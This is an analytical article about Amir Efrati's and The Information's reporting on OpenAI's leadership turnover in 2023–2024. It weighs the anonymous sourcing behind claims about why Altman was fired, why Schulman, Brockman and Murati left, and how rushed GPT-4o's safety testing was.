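# Amir Efrati's Reporting on OpenAI's Leadership Departures in 2024

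## Efrati, The Information and OpenAI before August 2024

Amir Efrati is a journalist and co-executive editor of The Information, a subscription news outlet that covers technology companies. In 2024 he co-wrote two of its main reports on leadership turnover at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The first, in August, concerned the president's leave and two departures. The second followed the chief technology officer's resignation in late September. Before these reports, OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Altman had returned within days, and by May 2024 both leaders of the company's best-known safety team had resigned.

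Efrati spent nine years at the Wall Street Journal, covering technology, health and criminal justice. According to his biography at The Information, he was the first to report the arrest of the fraudster Bernie Madoff. In 2013 he helped launch The Information, which Jessica Lessin, another Journal reporter, founded and still runs. *Inside (The) Information*, a 2016 profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, counted him among Lessin's "star reporters."

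Efrati's prizes come from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), a professional body for business journalists. SABEW's *2017 Best in Business Honorees* lists him for "Uber's Hell." He won again for work on the limits and dangers of self-driving cars, and the judges singled out "the depth of his sources inside the companies" (SABEW, *Travel/Transportation; Small*, 2019). SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Awards* names him as one of eight reporters who shared the small-newsroom award for breaking news for the package "OpenAI Fires Its CEO." In a one-sentence comment that Lessin republished in The Information, the judges wrote that the stories were well-sourced and gave good real-time context. That is a fair reason for a breaking-news prize, but it doesn't show whether the stories were right about the causes of the firing.

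### How an exclusive works

An exclusive about a company usually begins with a source who cannot safely speak in public, so the reporter knows the person's identity but withholds it from readers. Sifted (2023), a European outlet on startups, lists the usual reasons for anonymity: damage to a career, a non-disclosure agreement with an employer, and fear of retaliation. The Intercept's *Editorial Policies and Procedures* require reporters to work with editors on whether anonymity is justified and whether other evidence supports the facts. Newsrooms differ in the details, but readers generally have to rely on the outlet to judge a source they cannot identify.

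Readers get a short description of an anonymous source in place of a name, and its wording indicates how many sources there were and how close they were to the event. "A person with knowledge of the situation" is one person, while "several people" means that the reporters could at least compare accounts. For the August 2024 exits, The Information cited "a person with direct knowledge of the moves," which normally implies first-hand knowledge rather than office talk. Deccan Herald cited "three people familiar with his thinking" on the worries of OpenAI's chief scientist. Three sources are better than one, but these people were describing someone else's thoughts. Such descriptions don't reveal the source's job or what the source hoped to gain by talking.

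A single well-placed source can be enough to establish that an executive has resigned, because the claim is specific and the company or the executive will usually confirm or deny it soon. The same source is much weaker evidence of why the executive left, because motives are mixed, colleagues see only part of them, and nobody can issue a simple denial. Reports on departures nearly always contain both kinds of claim, often in one sentence and under one attribution.

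Shortly after Altman's firing, Reuters cited anonymous sources in reporting that OpenAI's board had received a letter about a supposed research breakthrough, but an anonymous source disputed the report to a reporter at The Verge. Pixel Envy's blog post *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* weighed Reuters's two sources against The Verge's one, and its author acknowledged not knowing how many The Information had. The post also distinguished between whether the board had received such a letter and whether any breakthrough had happened. Sources could confirm that the board received the letter without knowing whether there had been a breakthrough.

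Lessin put The Information's entire library behind a paywall from the start, at a price of up to $400 a year (Owens, *Inside The Information's paywall strategy*). Non-subscribers see the headline, the reporters' names and the opening paragraphs. In an interview with Scire (2021), in *The Information’s Jessica Lessin built a newsroom she wanted to work in*, Lessin responded to the charge that this locks the public out by saying that a big story gets "picked up by dozens and dozens of outlets" and so reaches millions anyway.

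She is right about the reach, but details get lost when other outlets repeat a story. When The Information reported in November 2023 that three OpenAI researchers had quit, Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, repeated the news with proper credit and nearly the same job descriptions. But its sentence on the resignations left out that the original report relied on "several people with knowledge of the situation." A reader who sees the story in five such places may also mistake one piece of reporting for five confirmations.

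An older complaint about the outlet is that Lessin is too close to the people it covers. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was a groomsman at her wedding, and by 2016 ten of the eleven most highly valued technology companies subscribed, according to CJR. Lessin replied that soft coverage would be bad business, since subscribers know which stories are true. The profile includes some evidence for her side, since The Information had published a harsh investigation of Tony Fadell, the founder of the smart-home company Nest, who later stepped down. Still, an outlet that sells scoops to the industry it reports on needs insiders to keep talking, which is a reason for caution when a story depends on one of them.

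### The November 2023 crisis

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Deccan Herald reported that four of the six directors forced him out, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Greg Brockman, the president and another co-founder, was removed as board chairman and resigned within hours. By Saturday, investors were trying to get Altman reinstated. Just after midnight on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join his company, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Before seven that morning, The Information reported that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and that Sutskever had signed their letter. Altman returned as chief executive within days. Sutskever apologized for his part, according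 to Hetzner's *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (2024).

Efrati's name is on at least five items from those days. One, written with Jon Victor, covered Brockman's resignation. Brockman announced his departure himself, so the news was public almost at once, and *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023) reported it the same evening. Another of Efrati's items, written with three colleagues, reported the interim chief executive's assurance that Microsoft still had confidence in the company.

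In an exclusive for The Information, Victor and Efrati reported that Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, Aleksander Madry, who headed a team evaluating potential risks from AI, and Szymon Sidor, a researcher at OpenAI for seven years, had told associates on Friday night that they had resigned. The reporters cited "several people with knowledge of the situation," which is solid support for an event of this kind. They interpreted the resignations as a sign of immense disappointment at Altman's removal and wrote that the departures also underscored "long-simmering divisions" over AI safety practices.

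Those two readings are hard to reconcile. If the board had removed Altman for moving too fast, Madry, as the head of a risk team, might have been expected to welcome the decision, but he resigned. His idea of safety may have differed from Sutskever's. Or loyalty to Altman, or anger at how the board had acted, may have mattered more that night than anyone's view of AI risk. The resignations are consistent with a divide over safety at OpenAI, but they are poor evidence that it caused the firing.

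Efrati had put forward the safety explanation early, in a brief he wrote alone. The Information published it, "OpenAI Leaders Split on AI ‘Safety’ Before Ousting Altman," about six hours after its first item on the firing, under a summary line that the divisions "could explain" the abrupt departure. A longer exclusive by Victor, Stephanie Palazzolo, Anissa Gardizy and Efrati gave more detail. Employees had argued before the firing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough, according to people with knowledge of the situation. The reporters also had a transcript of the all-hands meeting that followed, at which at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover." The reporters wrote that, to some employees, the question implied Sutskever may have felt Altman was commercializing the technology too quickly, at the expense of safety.

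The transcript is the strongest evidence in the story because it records what people said and does not depend on anyone's memory. But it shows only that employees asked a hostile question. The inference about Sutskever's motive relies on what some employees took the question to imply, and the reporters hedged it with "may have felt."

Other newsrooms reported similar accounts. The Japan Times (2023) cited a person familiar with the matter who described disagreements over safety, the speed of development and commercialization. It added that Altman's attempt to raise tens of billions of dollars for a chip venture may have played a role. Deccan Herald's three sources described Sutskever as increasingly worried about dangerous technology, and two of them said he also resented his diminished role at the company. The agreement on safety is some evidence, but because the sources are unnamed, readers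 cannot tell whether the outlets spoke to different people or the same few. OpenAI's internal memo, which The Information reported on the Saturday morning, attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out "malfeasance."

The reports that Efrati signed explained the crisis mainly as a conflict between safety and commercial speed. They established that the conflict existed, but the idea that it caused the firing was a reasonable, contestable guess that night. Witnesses later addressed the question in sworn testimony.

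### The exits of spring 2024

Altman regained his seat on the board in March 2024, after an investigation led by the nonprofit's directors cleared him over the events that preceded his firing. The next staffing news was the dismissal of two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Erin Woo and Palazzolo reported it in The Information; Efrati had no byline on the story. Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team and was an ally of Sutskever, while Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo cited one person with knowledge of the situation and wrote that it was not clear what the two had leaked. The source did not tell them that the dismissals were retaliation for the events of November, though the link to Sutskever might suggest it.

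In mid-May, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Jan Leike followed within hours, posting: "I resigned." Together they had led the Superalignment team. Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. This is hard because a system can learn to meet the literal goals of its training and still behave in ways nobody wanted. The Superalignment team studied how people could keep control of AI far more capable than themselves, whose work they might be unable to check. This problem did not fully exist yet. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 with a four-year goal and a promise of 20% of its existing computing resources, as Hetzner explained.

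The two men gave very different accounts of leaving. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI "that is both safe and beneficial" and that he was going to work on something personal to him. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." He also complained that his team had to fight for computing resources, according to The Decoder, a German site on AI. Within days, the press supported his complaint by reporting that the team had never received the computing power it was promised, as Goldman (2024) noted in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*.

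A signed statement is better evidence of why someone left than an anonymous colleague's opinion, and Leike's is the clearest of the period. Sutskever's calls for more caution, because departing employees have reasons to be gracious, and the scandals Goldman listed that month included leaks about OpenAI's aggressive tactics toward former employees. Other safety staff had also left. William Saunders left earlier in the year, and Daniel Kokotajlo left in April after losing confidence in the company. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure a week after Leike and suggested that the company was sowing division among people who raised concerns.

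Goldman also offered a less dramatic explanation, that people were leaving because OpenAI was changing from a research lab into a large business. Since ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had hired hundreds of people, many from product, sales and marketing, who joined researchers used to a noncommercial laboratory. Dozens of employees were still working on safety. On this view, the dispute over safety was the most severe effect of the company's change. The two explanations overlap considerably, which is partly why later departures were so hard to interpret.

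By July 2024, Altman was chief executive and a director again, and Brockman, who had come back with him, was president. Mira Murati was chief technology officer. Pachocki, who had resigned in November but evidently returned, had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. John Schulman, one of the 11 co-founders, was still among the company's research leaders. Peter Deng, whom Fortune (2024) described as vice president of consumer product, had joined the year before after working at Meta, Uber and Airtable.

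Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph held senior research posts, and Zoph worked on post-training. A language model first learns to predict text by training on large amounts of it, which makes the model capable but awkward to use. In post-training, researchers adjust the model with sample answers and people's ratings of its output until it follows instructions, holds a conversation and declines certain requests. Much of the practical work on alignment happens at this stage, along with much of the work that determines whether a product is pleasant to use and ready to ship, and the people in charge of post-training were responsible for both.

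## The August 2024 report on Schulman, Brockman and Deng

On Monday, August 5, 2024, The Information published "Trio of OpenAI Leaders Depart, Take Leave of Absence," an exclusive by Stephanie Palazzolo, Jon Victor and Efrati. Brockman was taking an extended leave, Schulman had gone to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, and Deng had left. The reporters wrote that the moves appeared to be unrelated but showed that OpenAI's leadership had "yet to stabilize" after Altman's firing and rehiring.

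### What one source supported

The reporters described all three moves as previously unreported and cited one person with direct knowledge. That attribution ends the sentence about Deng, but it refers to "the moves", so it presumably covers Schulman and Brockman too.

Readers did not have to rely on this person for long. Schulman and Brockman posted on X that Monday, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that Deng had left, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI co-founders step back as Schulman leaves for rival Anthropic*. Brockman's post seems to have come after the exclusive. A thread on the forum LessWrong, *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, began with Schulman's statement and The Information's report, and Brockman's post was added as an update. Reports of Deng's exit relied on The Information for longer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus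 of senior talent*, credited the outlet for the news on Tuesday afternoon and had no immediate reply from OpenAI.

All three facts were correct, but the three men did not leave together. The spokesperson said that Deng had left "in recent months," and Data Center Dynamics placed his exit earlier in the year. The opening of The Information's report did not date it. The three changes became public on the same day, but at least one was not new. A headline about all three suggests a joint walkout, which naturally leads readers to suspect a common cause.

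### The reasons for each move

Schulman had worked at OpenAI for almost nine years, since finishing his doctorate at Berkeley. He led its work on reinforcement training, in which researchers score a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more like those that scored well, and he played a large part in developing ChatGPT. In a note to colleagues, which he also posted, he wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He expected to find people at Anthropic who were deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, since OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area."

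This is hard to reconcile with the complaint in May by Leike, who had also moved to Anthropic by then, that his team had to fight for computing resources. Both men may have described their own experience accurately. Much of Schulman's work improved products that OpenAI was selling, so the company had a commercial reason to pay for it, while Leike's team studied how to control systems that did not exist yet. Alternatively, Schulman may have been speaking out of politeness. He wrote that his old teams would thrive without him, and Altman replied in public that he was "a great friend to all of us."

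In late September the Wall Street Journal published a less favorable account. According to the technology site Beebom's summary, Schulman was disappointed that OpenAI had failed to bring Sutskever back, and frustrated by internal conflict and the company's departure from its original mission. Sutskever had never returned to the office after Altman's reinstatement. Altman and Brockman tried to win him over, bringing cards and letters from researchers and engineers, and at one point Sutskever suggested he would come back. Brockman later told him that OpenAI was withdrawing the offer.

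Beebom presented the disappointment as the cause of Schulman's exit without saying who had told the Journal about it. A colleague could easily know that Schulman was unhappy about Sutskever and still be wrong about whether he would otherwise have stayed. Still, the Journal's account and Schulman's note can mostly be reconciled. Schulman denied one specific reason for leaving, but he did not deny being tired of the conflict. He could truthfully write that he wanted to do alignment research elsewhere while leaving out why OpenAI no longer appealed to him. Only the reported concern about the mission fits badly with his praise for the leadership, and the two could both be true, since a company can fund alignment research well and still become more commercial than one of its founders would like.

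Brockman called his leave a "sabbatical through end of year" and wrote that it was his first chance to relax since he co-founded OpenAI nine years earlier. He added that "we still have a safe AGI to build." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The Journal reported that staff complaints about his way of working were another reason for the leave.

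Brockman could have been both exhausted after nine years and wearing out his colleagues, but the two reasons differ on how far the leave was his own idea. The leave was a sign of trouble at the top if the company needed him away from staff for a while, but it is weak evidence of trouble if he simply wanted a rest. His post doesn't show which reason is right, because he would probably have written much the same thing in either case.

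Brockman returned on Tuesday, November 12, 2024, about seven weeks before his sabbatical was due to end. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Co-Founder Returns to Startup After Monthslong Leave* (2024) broke the news, citing a person familiar with an internal memo, and OpenAI confirmed it. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns to ChatGPT maker* (2024) noted his post that the "longest vacation of my life" was complete. According to the memo, he and Altman had been working on a new role for him focused on significant technical challenges.

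The return settled a doubt that the technology writer M.G. Siegler had raised in August, when he pointed out in *OpenAI Generates More Turmoil* that people had kept saying Sutskever would come back too. The new role is harder to interpret. A job focused on technical problems would be a sensible response to complaints about how a president dealt with staff, but it would also suit someone who had started as OpenAI's chief technology officer and preferred technical work.

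Much less is known about Deng's departure. Data Center Dynamics quoted the other two men at length but had no statement from him. His biography at Felicis, the venture capital firm where he became a general partner, mentions that he led the team working on ChatGPT, but not why he left. Deng was a vice president of product, and he may have left because OpenAI had recently hired a chief product officer above him, but this is a guess, and the coverage of his exit did not give it as his reason.

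### Unrelated exits and an unsettled leadership

Unrelated departures can still reveal something about a company, because the same upheaval can make people more likely to leave for their own separate reasons. Schulman wanted technical work and Brockman wanted a rest. In a settled company, some people with wishes like these stay anyway, because they trust the leadership and expect things to go well. After the nine months OpenAI had just been through, an ordinary reason for leaving could be enough, so the crisis would have increased the number of exits without being anyone's stated reason.

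The two halves of the reporters' inference are compatible, but "show" was too strong a word. If a company has 20 senior leaders and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, three exits a year would be normal, even without a crisis. These numbers are invented, and the real ones might look much worse for OpenAI. But a reporter who infers instability from departures needs to compare them with OpenAI's own turnover before November 2023 or with turnover at other startups growing as fast. The resignations of Sutskever and Leike in May were better evidence of instability than anything in the August report, since both men had been close to the disputes.

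The reporters wrote that the moves "appear" unrelated. They could hardly have made a stronger claim, because it was about the motives of three people, and one source's direct knowledge of the moves could not establish those.

Other people suggested common causes. Kokotajlo, the safety researcher who had left in April, told Fortune (2024) later in August that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized." He also had the impression that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since November, though he acknowledged that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. This might describe Schulman's situation, despite his denial, but it does not explain why Brockman, who was supposedly gaining power, went on leave, or why Deng, who worked on products, left.

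Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that some social media users speculated that Altman was driving people away. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, had said in May that he misled the board "on multiple occasions" about safety processes. This explanation for the August departures again fits Brockman poorly, because he had quit in protest when the board fired Altman and later worked with Altman to plan his new job.

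Siegler considered burnout, the large sums early employees had made by selling shares, rumors that OpenAI would become a for-profit company, and coincidence. He leaned towards the tension between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and what it had become. The share sales deserve more attention than they got. Employees who have become rich are freer to act on any reason for leaving, so the money could have led more long-serving staff to leave even if the board had never fired Altman. The departures would then share a cause, but not the one The Information's reporters had in mind.

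Knowing when each man decided to leave would help separate these possibilities, because decisions that cluster after a single event are more suspicious than announcements that cluster on a single day. Messages written before the exits, or testimony under oath, would be better evidence than farewell posts. If the November crisis drove people out, departures should also have risen after it, and more so among people close to the fight than among product managers.

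The Journal supplied a little evidence of this kind. Schulman's reported disappointment over Sutskever traces back to November 2023, so the crisis was probably more than background for him. The complaints about Brockman suggest a management problem that could have existed without the crisis. The only visible link between the two cases is a weak one, that Brockman delivered the message that ended the attempt to bring Sutskever back. The reporters' word "unrelated" therefore seems fairly accurate for the immediate reasons, at least for the two men whose reasons anyone has reported.

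### How many founders remained

Many outlets conveyed the scale of the turnover by counting the founders who remained, but their counts differed. The South China Morning Post counted two, Altman and the researcher Wojciech Zaremba. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing TechCrunch, counted three of 11. On September 26, Fortune published one article (2024) that counted three, including Brockman, who was on sabbatical, and another (2024) in which only Altman and Zaremba were "still working full-time."

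The counts of two and three remaining founders differ only in whether they include Brockman, who was on leave but had not resigned. Three is the better figure because a leave is not a departure, and Bloomberg used that figure after he returned.

Both figures make the recent losses look larger than they were. Siegler went through the 11 names in OpenAI's 2015 announcement. Elon Musk quit the board in 2018. Trevor Blackwell and Vicki Cheung left in 2017 and Durk Kingma in 2018, and Pamela Vagata may have stayed less than a year. Andrej Karpathy left in 2017, returned in 2023 and left again just under a year later. So five of the eight founders missing in August 2024 had apparently been gone for about six years or longer. A fairer count starts with the six who were at OpenAI in 2023. Of those, Karpathy, Sutskever and Schulman had since left and Brockman was on leave, which is still a heavy loss.

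On August 13 Palazzolo wrote about the departures again, without Efrati or Victor, in The Information's AI Agenda newsletter. In "The Rising Guard at OpenAI," she called upper management "a bit of a revolving door" and also mentioned internal reorganizations, but she wrote that others had already risen to fill the gaps. The Information illustrated the piece with a photograph of Pachocki, the new chief scientist. OpenAI had also just hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer. A company that can replace its leaders this quickly may be in better shape than its departures suggest, although it takes time to see whether people who have just been promoted or reorganized will stay.

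## The September 2024 exits and the report on their causes

Three more leaders resigned from OpenAI six weeks after Palazzolo wrote about the people rising to fill gaps in its leadership. Murati told Altman on the morning of September 25, 2024, that she was leaving and announced it that afternoon, according to Axios' *OpenAI execs aim to reassure staff after big departures* (2024). In a note to staff, reprinted in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*, she thanked Altman and Brockman for trusting her to lead the technical organization. She wrote that "this moment feels right" because OpenAI had just released new speech technology and o1, a model built for reasoning and mathematics. She said she was leaving "to create the time and space to do my own exploration."

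Altman replied with public thanks and promised to say more about the transition. Later that day he announced that McGrew, the chief research officer, and Zoph, the vice president of research who headed post-training, were also leaving. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* quotes his post as saying that the three "made these decisions independently of each other and amicably." Mark Chen took over research as senior vice president, alongside Pachocki, who was already chief scientist. Altman called Chen the long-term choice to succeed McGrew but acknowledged that the change had come sooner than planned.

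Murati and Altman announced these exits, so The Information did not break the news. The outlet followed with two items that do not carry Efrati's name. The first was a brief, "Two More OpenAI Leaders Departing," which appears on Woo's author page. The second was the next day's newsletter, in which Palazzolo and Kalley Huang wondered whether prospective investors had known that the three were about to leave.

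Altman's word "independently" could mean that Murati, McGrew and Zoph had not planned to leave together, or that each had a separate reason. The first reading is plausible, since he explained that the company had announced everything on one day to allow a smooth handover, and the shared date therefore doesn't prove a shared decision. But only hours passed between Murati's conversation with him and the news about McGrew and Zoph. Either those two already meant to leave, or her resignation influenced their decisions, in which case the decisions were not independent.

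The description of Murati's exit as amicable is also open to doubt. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, pointed out that she had given Altman only a few hours' notice and had hired her own public relations advisers. She may have distrusted the company, or she may have feared a leak and had plans of her own to protect.

OpenAI was then finalizing a funding round of about $6.5 billion at a $150 billion valuation and edging toward for-profit status, according to Axios' *OpenAI hits more turbulence* (2024). A source in Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) said the company had promised investors they could have their money back if it did not complete the for-profit restructuring within two years. Speaking in Turin the day after the exits, Altman denied that the restructuring had caused them. The Information's nightly column, *Altman’s Spin Versus Reality* (2024),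 accepted his point that OpenAI had been discussing the idea for almost a year, but complained that he was denying something nobody had suggested.

### Turf wars, burnout and pay

On September 26, The Information published "Behind OpenAI's Staff Churn: Turf Wars, Burnout, Compensation Demands." Its author pages credit the article to Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati. Transformer summarized the article as reporting that burnout and "turf wars" between executives had made matters worse, and that Altman had avoided difficult decisions and left Murati to make them.

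According to Lessin's (2024) newsletter *OpenAI's Leadership Crisis Exposes Deeper Issues*, which recommended the story to readers, the story opened in the fall of 2023, when board members questioned staff, including Murati, about how Altman managed people and his tendency to set leaders against each other. The board members worried that OpenAI would lose key researchers and executives as a result, and the reporters wrote that these concerns now "appear prescient." People did leave, but the board's firing of Altman set off a crisis that probably drove out some of the people it had hoped to keep. The exits therefore do not show that the board's diagnosis of Altman was correct.

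Turf wars at an AI company are often about computing power. Training a large model occupies many specialized chips for a long time, and other groups can't use those chips in the meantime, so a researcher who loses the argument may be unable to run the experiment. After the three exits, co-founder Zaremba posted under his own name that he and Zoph had had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1," as Kahn, Goldman and Hays reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (2024).

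If Altman avoided disputes like this, Murati had to settle them and disappoint one side or the other, perhaps without enough authority to enforce her decisions. Kahn and colleagues' sources also placed her between the research teams she oversaw and commercial teams eager to release products, and they described her soothing staff whom Brockman had upset. Still, a chief executive who leaves technical disputes to the chief technology officer may be delegating rather than avoiding them. The difference depends on whether Altman backed her decisions or let people go around her, which neither Transformer nor Lessin mentioned.

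Altman did not avoid every hard decision. Kahn and colleagues' source said he insisted on releasing o1 quickly while many of Murati's teams objected. He may have been firm about launch dates but evasive about quarrels between colleagues, in which case both accounts are true.

Widespread burnout at OpenAI is plausible. *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Altman's note about the exits, in which he called the leaders' jobs "relentless" and "all-consuming." The Information's nightly column interpreted the staff churn report as a sign that the usual pressures of a startup "simply wore people down." It also cited an answer from ChatGPT in support, presumably as a joke.

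It is harder to show that burnout made any particular person resign. Murati's spokesperson told Kahn and colleagues that it had played no part in her decision. The denial may well be true, although few executives would want to announce that they were exhausted, especially before starting something new. The spokesperson was not speaking for McGrew or Zoph. The staff churn report could therefore be right about the company even if burnout did not cause Murati's resignation, the best-known case.

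Few details about pay are available. Lessin mentioned frustrations over compensation but didn't elaborate. Lan Xi, on the Chinese social network Weibo, relayed The Information's reporting that Altman had made overtime normal to launch products quickly, and that employees felt their pay did not match the pressure. A translated post is a poor source for specifics, but the general complaint is unsurprising at a company whose valuation was reaching $150 billion while rivals competed for the same researchers.

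Pay also differs from the other two causes because a company can fix it by offering more. Someone who demands a raise is often willing to stay, so the demand leads to an exit only if the company refuses or if a raise cannot outweigh the person's other reasons for leaving. Pay seems a likelier explanation for the exits of researchers with offers from rivals than for Murati's exit, since she announced no new job.

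### Pace and safety testing

Two other accounts focused much more on how fast OpenAI was releasing models. In the first, the Wall Street Journal's *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI*, Seetharaman (2024) counted more than 20 researchers and executives who had quit that year. Current and former employees told her that the company had rushed product announcements and safety testing. Some colleagues defended the commercial turn as necessary to pay for models that cost billions of dollars, while others believed that money had corrupted the culture. Tim Shi, an early employee who was by then chief technology officer of the startup Cresta, said on the record that "product-first culture is very different from research culture."

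Seetharaman's main example was GPT-4o, a model that works with voice and images as well as text. OpenAI's executives wanted to present it in May 2024, just before Google's annual developer conference. They asked researchers for more thorough safety tests than originally planned but gave them only nine days. The safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. They concluded from incomplete data that the model was safe enough to release. People familiar with the project said another analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or talk them into dangerous or illegal acts.

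OpenAI disputes that finding, saying that a flaw in the method inflated the later scores and that GPT-4o deserved its "medium" rating. The rating matters because the company had promised not to release any model it rated "high" or "critical" on a safety measure. Only the test data could settle which analysis was right. But being right about the rating would not answer the complaint about the schedule, since a rushed test can still produce the right result.

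The schedule is the better-supported part of the story. The Washington Post had already reported that OpenAI squeezed the tests into a single week. One of its three sources said "we basically failed at the process," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. That report came out before Murati resigned, so her colleagues had not made up the complaint afterwards to explain her exit. Kahn and colleagues wrote in Fortune on October 1 that multiple sources had independently confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline. The three newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people, but OpenAI could have said in its published replies that testing took longer, and it did not.

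Seetharaman reported that Murati had repeatedly delayed products, including search and voice, because she thought they weren't ready. But when safety teams pleaded for more time on GPT-4o, Murati told them that the launch date could not change, according to Kahn and colleagues' source. She evidently didn't always favor caution or always side with the product teams, so it is risky to treat her resignation as a protest about safety.

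Kahn and colleagues also reported a newer dispute, over o1, which OpenAI had unveiled on September 12, less than two weeks before the exits. One source told them that some staff found the model too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. The source said Altman wanted it out quickly to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Post-training, which Zoph had led, normally ends before a launch but was still going on weeks later.

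The article's account of o1 is less well supported than its account of GPT-4o. Its opening refers to "many" staff who thought o1 wasn't ready, but the detailed passage refers to "some" and relies mostly on one person. OpenAI responded with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of its board's safety committee, who said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluation. They were better placed to judge than most outsiders, but they also shared responsibility for overseeing the company's safety decisions. Zaremba's post confirms that people fought during o1's development, but over computing power rather than whether to release the model.

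Kahn and colleagues reported that Murati's spokesperson denied that burnout or the rush to release models had led her to leave. The spokesperson said she had been "coming off big wins" and felt it was the right time to go, and called handling staff conflicts a typical part of a senior executive's job. That is close to conceding that the conflicts existed while denying that they drove her out. The article therefore gives good evidence that Murati worked under this strain, but much weaker evidence that she left because of it.

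Some employees suspected that Altman regarded Murati as disloyal, another possible reason that had little to do with launches. At a staff meeting on the day of his firing, she was the only executive who said the board had told her in advance, 12 hours before the announcement. According to Axios, the New York Times reported in March 2024 that she had played a pivotal role in his removal, and she responded that the former board was trying to make her a scapegoat. She had told staff that she gave individual directors feedback about Altman when they contacted her, and that he already knew her views. Kahn and colleagues presented Altman's distrust only as speculation among employees.

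The claim of tension over pace and product rests on the Journal, Fortune and the earlier Washington Post report. Efrati's report supports it only indirectly. Transformer credited the rushed testing to the Journal and attributed only the burnout, the turf wars and Altman's avoidance of decisions to The Information. Lessin linked the burnout and infighting to OpenAI's rapid change from a research lab into a large company, and if Lan Xi relayed it correctly, the reporters connected overtime to fast launches. This is evidence that employees were driven hard, but not that anyone left over rushed safety tests or the wider neglect of safety that Leike had alleged in May.

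In the Journal's account, employees accused OpenAI both of rushing and of losing its lead. These complaints are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. Cutting the tests on a finished model brings its release forward by a few weeks but does nothing to speed up the training of the next one. Seetharaman reported that GPT-5, the expected next leap, had met setbacks and delays while rivals released models roughly on par with OpenAI's. A company in that position has more reason to rush out whatever it has ready. Altman's reported motive for releasing o1 quickly, to reassure investors, fits this pattern. The hurry may even have slowed research, since some longtime employees thought product work was taking attention away from it.

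The objection to the word "lost" has some merit, since OpenAI had just released o1, which some observers considered a significant advance in reasoning. The Information's newsletter made the more careful point that rivals are often close behind. A shrinking lead is enough to explain the rush.

### Three heads of post-training

The exits disrupted OpenAI's post-training team, which had three heads in little more than two months while it was still refining o1. Schulman left in early August. The Information's nightly column identified Zoph as his successor, and Zoph resigned about seven weeks later. In October the job went to Liam Fedus, who had helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, and the senior researcher Luke Metz announced at the same time that he was leaving, according to McKay's *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs*.

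The Information then reported that the research organization was in upheaval after Fedus's promotion and that several researchers had asked to switch teams. They may have objected to Fedus, or they may have joined the team to work for Zoph or Schulman and seen no reason to stay. Some may have already wanted to move and used the reorganization as a chance to ask. The requests are a better sign of disruption than the promotion, because researchers decide for themselves whether to accept a new manager. It is hard to judge how serious the upheaval became without knowing how many researchers asked to move or how large the team was.

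Fortune (2024) relayed a report in The Information, based on two anonymous sources, that Murati was trying to recruit OpenAI employees without telling them whether they would join a startup or an existing company. Zoph was planning a startup, according to a brief on Woo's page at The Information. Some of the later turnover may therefore have followed from the September exits, without any separate grievance.

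None of these follow-ups can be credited to Efrati. The news aggregator Ben's Bites listed the story about the transfer requests without a byline, and Fortune credited the recruiting story only to The Information. Palazzolo alone wrote "The OpenAI Researchers Who Matter Now," a second survey of the people replacing those who had left, published on October 1. She told readers she drew on current and former employees and on competitors. Competitors may know well which researchers are valuable, since they are trying to hire them, but they also benefit if OpenAI looks unstable.

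Fedus also left, in 2025, to found a materials science startup, and OpenAI agreed to invest in it, as McKay reported in *OpenAI’s Post-Training Head Liam Fedus Departs to Launch AI-Powered Materials Science Startup*. OpenAI presumably would not have funded his company if they had fallen out, so his exit counts as turnover but not as evidence of a quarrel. Zoph and Metz, who had also left, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

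### A memo among women staff

After Murati and then Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left OpenAI, Palazzolo reported in The Information that some of the remaining women thought management was not doing enough to promote and retain women. One employee had circulated a memo to other women arguing that women and nonbinary staff who already did important work behind the scenes should hold more visible leadership positions. Palazzolo is the only reporter named on the story.

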